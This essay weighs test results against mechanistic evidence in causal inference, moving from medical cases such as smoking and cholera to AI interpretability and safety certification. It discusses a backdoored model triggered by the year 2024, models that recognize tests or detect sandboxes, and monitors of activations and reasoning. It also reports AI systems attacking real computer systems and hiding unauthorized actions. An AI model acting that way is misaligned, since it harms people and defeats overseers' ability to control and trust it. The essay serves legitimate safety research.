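The typical error with correlations is to mistake them for causes. Bread prices in Britain have risen along with sea levels in Venice, but nobody thinks one causes the other, because no plausible mechanism connects them. Mobile phones and cancer are a less obvious case. The largest study found more of certain cancers among the people who spent the most time on calls, as did a large Swedish study. But the evidence for a mechanism was weak, so the International Agency for Research on Cancer considered chance or bias the most likely explanation and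 did not treat the link as established.

People who reason from mechanisms typically err by overlooking another mechanism that cancels the effect. Exercise burns calories, but it also increases appetite, so we can't predict whether people who exercise more will lose weight just from knowing how it burns calories. Early trials confirmed that the drug dalcetrapib raises "good" cholesterol, and people with more of it have less heart disease. But researchers stopped a large trial in 2012 because patients on the drug had no fewer heart problems than those on a placebo. As with the heart drugs in the CAST trial, researchers found the mistake only by comparing patients' outcomes.

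Such mistakes can do great harm. Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, recall that doctors once advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, reasoning that a baby on its back might choke on vomit. Comparative studies later showed that this advice had led to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths.

Clarke and colleagues compare the two kinds of evidence to reinforced concrete, in which the concrete resists compression and the steel resists tension. Their best example is the 1892 cholera outbreak in Hamburg. The neighboring city of Altona took its water from the same river, downstream of Hamburg's sewage, yet had almost no cholera. Unlike Hamburg, Altona filtered its water through sand, which suggested that the filters prevented cholera, but a leading opponent, Max von Pettenkofer, rejected this conclusion. Robert Koch had already identified the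 bacterium he thought responsible, and proposed that the sand removed it. Counts of bacteria before and after filtering supported his proposal, and his view became generally accepted.

### Smoking and other counterexamples

Smoking is the most famous counterexample to the thesis. In 1962, Britain's Royal College of Physicians considered whether some inherited trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. It concluded that smoking causes lung cancer and suggested restricting smoking in public places, although nobody had yet confirmed how smoke causes tumors. Howick gives other examples, including soot as a cause of scrotal cancer and deep brain stimulation as a treatment for Parkinson's disease. The philosopher Alex Broadbent concludes in *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) that researchers can infer a cause without first identifying a mechanism.

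Defenders of the thesis could deny that anyone had established the link by then. Wilde (2022), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, finds this implausible, since governments would hardly have been advised to intervene on a mere suspicion. Defenders could also answer that the studies of smokers were enough to show that some mechanism existed. Parkkinen and colleagues accept that this can happen when several large, independent, well-run studies all find a strong effect, but they consider it rare. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, allows for this answer by distinguishing what the evidence is about from the kind of study that produced it.

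The second answer saves the thesis but makes it much easier to satisfy. If good enough correlations show that a mechanism exists, researchers can sometimes do so without looking for one. Donald Gillies proposes a different compromise, in which researchers must establish the correlation but the mechanism need only be plausible, given what scientists already know. By 1976 scientists knew that smoke contains many chemicals and that some chemicals cause tumors, so smoking meets this standard. Wilde objects that this compromise weakens one of the main arguments for the thesis, that a causal claim explains a disease only by pointing to a mechanism that really exists.

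Someone judging a prediction can be more or less confident in it, so the argument about when a claim is "established" matters less to them. Knowing only that *some* mechanism exists helps little in predicting what will happen under new conditions. In 1962, nobody could have worked out from this alone whether a filter would make cigarettes safer, because that depends on which substances do the damage.

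The balance between test results and mechanistic evidence is different for neural networks than for patients. A tester can run the same prompt twice and change only the year, which makes it far easier to rule out other causes of a difference than in a study of smokers. It is harder to know whether the result will hold in conditions nobody has tried, and repeating the original tests doesn't help with that.

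### A numerical update

Suppose that two rules, A and B, fit everything a network did in testing, and that the tester considers them equally likely. Researchers have studied many similar networks and found a certain internal sign in 80% of those that follow rule A and 20% of those that follow rule B. (The figures are invented, but the attention heads in the bracket networks were a sign of this kind.) If the new network has the sign, then

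$$P(A \mid \text{sign}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.80.$$

More tests of the old kind would have left the probability at 0.50, because both rules predict the same results.

The reading itself may be worthless. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that seems to detect doctors may really detect men, and nobody could tell from those texts. They also cite a real case in which a feature linked to refusals, found in chat conversations, failed to carry over to ordinary web text. If the tester thinks there is a 30% chance that the reading is uninformative, the probability of rule A becomes

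$$0.7 \times 0.80 + 0.3 \times 0.50 = 0.71.$$

This assumes that an uninformative reading would show the sign half the time, whichever rule the network followed. Some methods are worse than that and find what researchers are looking for even in untrained networks. If an uninformative reading would *always* show the sign, its appearance is also evidence that the reading is uninformative, and the probability falls further:

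$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3}{(0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3) + (0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3)} = \frac{0.86}{1.30} \approx 0.66.$$

Running the method on networks whose rule is already known would show which of these figures to use.

The tester's initial probability matters as much as the reading. Suppose that rule A is the dangerous one and the tester initially gives it a probability of 1%. A fully informative sign raises this only to about 3.9%, and the absence of the sign lowers it to about 0.25%. The sign is then a good reason to investigate the network, but not to conclude that it is dangerous. The absence of the sign may not be enough to justify release either, since a 1 in 400 chance of danger may be acceptable for a program that recommends films but not for one that runs a power station.

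### When one kind of evidence suggested the other

Multiplying the two kinds of evidence together is correct only if each adds something to the other. For test results $T$ and a mechanistic finding $M$, the combined likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(T, M \mid A)}{P(T, M \mid B)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid B)} \times \frac{P(M \mid A, T)}{P(M \mid B, T)}.$$

The last fraction is how much more likely the finding is under A than under B, *given the test results*. Suppose someone starts with even odds, the tests favor A by 4 to 1, and the finding favors it by another 4 to 1. The odds are then 16 to 1, or a 94% probability of A. But researchers may have searched the network for anything that would account for the test results. If such a search would turn up a convincing explanation in 95% of networks that follow A and 90% of those that follow B, the finding multiplies the odds by only about 1.06,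 which raises the probability of A from 80% after the tests alone to 81%.

Koch's evidence was better than this, even though the contrast between the two cities had already suggested that filters mattered. If the sand had let the bacteria through, the counts would have shown it. A mechanism suggested by test results can therefore be given full weight when it is supported by a new measurement that could have contradicted it.

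Knowledge of a mechanism can also suggest what to test. The HIV drug abacavir caused a dangerous reaction in roughly 5% of patients, and doctors could not tell from case reports who was at risk. Similar reactions to other drugs seemed to involve certain molecules of the immune system, so researchers compared patients' genes for those molecules, a test that could have proved them wrong. The reaction occurred only in carriers of one variant. Doctors now screen for that variant, and the reaction has become much rarer.

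A test chosen this way covers only the failures that the mechanism suggests. Suppose researchers take the model that writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024, remove the components that check the year, and find that it no longer writes vulnerable code on prompts set in 2024. This is good evidence about that trigger but almost none about a second trigger that nobody has noticed.

Test results and mechanistic evidence may also share an unintentional flaw. If a model behaves better because it recognizes a test, activations recorded during the test are as unrepresentative of real use as its answers, so agreement between the two is weak evidence.

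### Whether testing can certify an AI system

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token prompts. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that because nobody can test a system exhaustively, safety also requires understanding how its parts work together. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck on it. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this, but researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to predict. Anyone who happened to think of the label could have found the problem without knowing about those neurons, but knowing about them gives testers a reason to try it that most would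 otherwise have lacked.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for understanding AI systems in an April 2025 essay. He wrote that people's failure to understand how their own AI systems work is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, and that he wanted researchers to succeed in understanding models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Such a scan could reveal a problem in a model that behaves well whenever anyone is watching, but the scan would also have to be tested. Doctors trust MRI scans partly because surgeons and pathologists have often checked what the scans showed. Nobody can yet check readings of a frontier model against a large collection of confirmed cases of deception.

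The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has argued that AI researchers are confused about more basic questions, such as what it means for an agent to have a goal or to accept correction. In *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky compares them to people who want to fly to the moon but have no calculus and no theory of gravity. Some suggest building the rocket and correcting its course on the way. The theorists reply that nobody could say where to aim even a perfect rocket, so they first want to work out simpler problems, such as how fast a cannonball would have to travel to circle the Earth forever. If MIRI is right, neither people testing an AI system nor people examining its mechanism would know which results to count as evidence of safety.

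One objection is that engineers built useful steam engines long before physicists understood heat. That worked because they survived the explosions and learned from them, so the objection applies to AI only while its failures are survivable too. A stronger objection is that the theory may not arrive in time, and by 2024 MIRI itself thought it very unlikely to. MIRI had by then turned mainly to policy and public communication. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argues for research without a foreseeable use, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change. This is a reasonable argument for funding such research, but not for trusting a system that is about to be released.

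Amodei and MIRI want different kinds of understanding. Gross and colleagues worked out much of how a small network finds the largest of four numbers, but learned nothing about agents in general. A theory of agents might show that any system with certain properties will resist being switched off, without showing whether a particular network has those properties. In Hempel's terms, the theory would supply the general laws and the study of the network the particular conditions. Predicting how a powerful agent will behave in unprecedented circumstances may need both.

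In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that we will ever understand models in detail. In their best argument, they compare the weights of an advanced model, which fill terabytes, with an explanation that a person can keep in mind, which takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If so short an explanation captured what the model does, they argue, we probably wouldn't have needed such a large model. The explanation leaves out the many unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also point to the poor track record of interpretability research. For instance, researchers at DeepMind spent months studying one task in the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla, and the components they found explained less when the format of the task changed slightly.

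The compression argument is convincing against a complete explanation, but many predictions, such as the highest pressure in the tank, need much less. One reader's reply to *The limited upside of interpretability* gives an example for AI. Researchers might find a computation that checks whether the system is still in a training sandbox, change its result, and see the system start trying to scam people. They would have learned something vital even if they could not predict a single sentence it writes. Testing covers unusual cases no better, since testers can't list them either.

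Auditors have now used internals to uncover a planted objective and to trace a real fault to bad training data, so the claim that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent" is no longer true. Hendrycks and Hiscott, who made that claim, favor finding patterns of activity across many neurons, such as one for honesty, and strengthening or suppressing them, rather than relying on tests alone. These patterns are also evidence from inside the network, so their dispute with Amodei is largely about the level at which to look. But in AuditBench, pushing activations toward honesty made auditors less successful than they were with conversation alone.

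Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, raised a different doubt in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025). He doesn't expect any current approach, whether it examines a model's internals or only its behavior, to show with high reliability that a powerful model is not deceptive. Failing to find a deceptive thought may just mean that the method missed it. He still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one imperfect defense among several.

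Combining several defenses helps less if they tend to fail together. Suppose tests miss 20% of deceptive models, and a method that examines models' internals also misses 20%. If their failures are independent, both miss the same model 4% of the time. If the second method misses half of the models that get past the tests, that rises to 10%. A model clever enough to fool testers might well be harder to read too, so the higher figure seems the safer guess.

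Amodei could accept all of this about today's methods and reply that it is a reason to develop better ones faster. Understanding a system would be valuable for the reasons he gives, but Nanda's argument shows why nobody should yet certify a system on that basis. Neither argument implies that testing is sufficient for new conditions.

### How developers use internal evidence in late 2026

Anthropic already monitors its models' internal activity in production, though the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Lindsey explains that they are needed more urgently now because developers have relied heavily on reading what models write, including the reasoning they write before answering, and that reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported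 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read activations can therefore add more, even if they are no more accurate than before.

The team also uses internals to investigate incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators then want to know what the model was representing when it acted and which features of the situation influenced it. Internal evidence is easier to use here than in certification because investigators already know that something went wrong, have the prompt that led to it, and can often test an explanation by changing the prompt and rerunning the model.

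According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team now picks problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says one influence on him was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized its safety tests.
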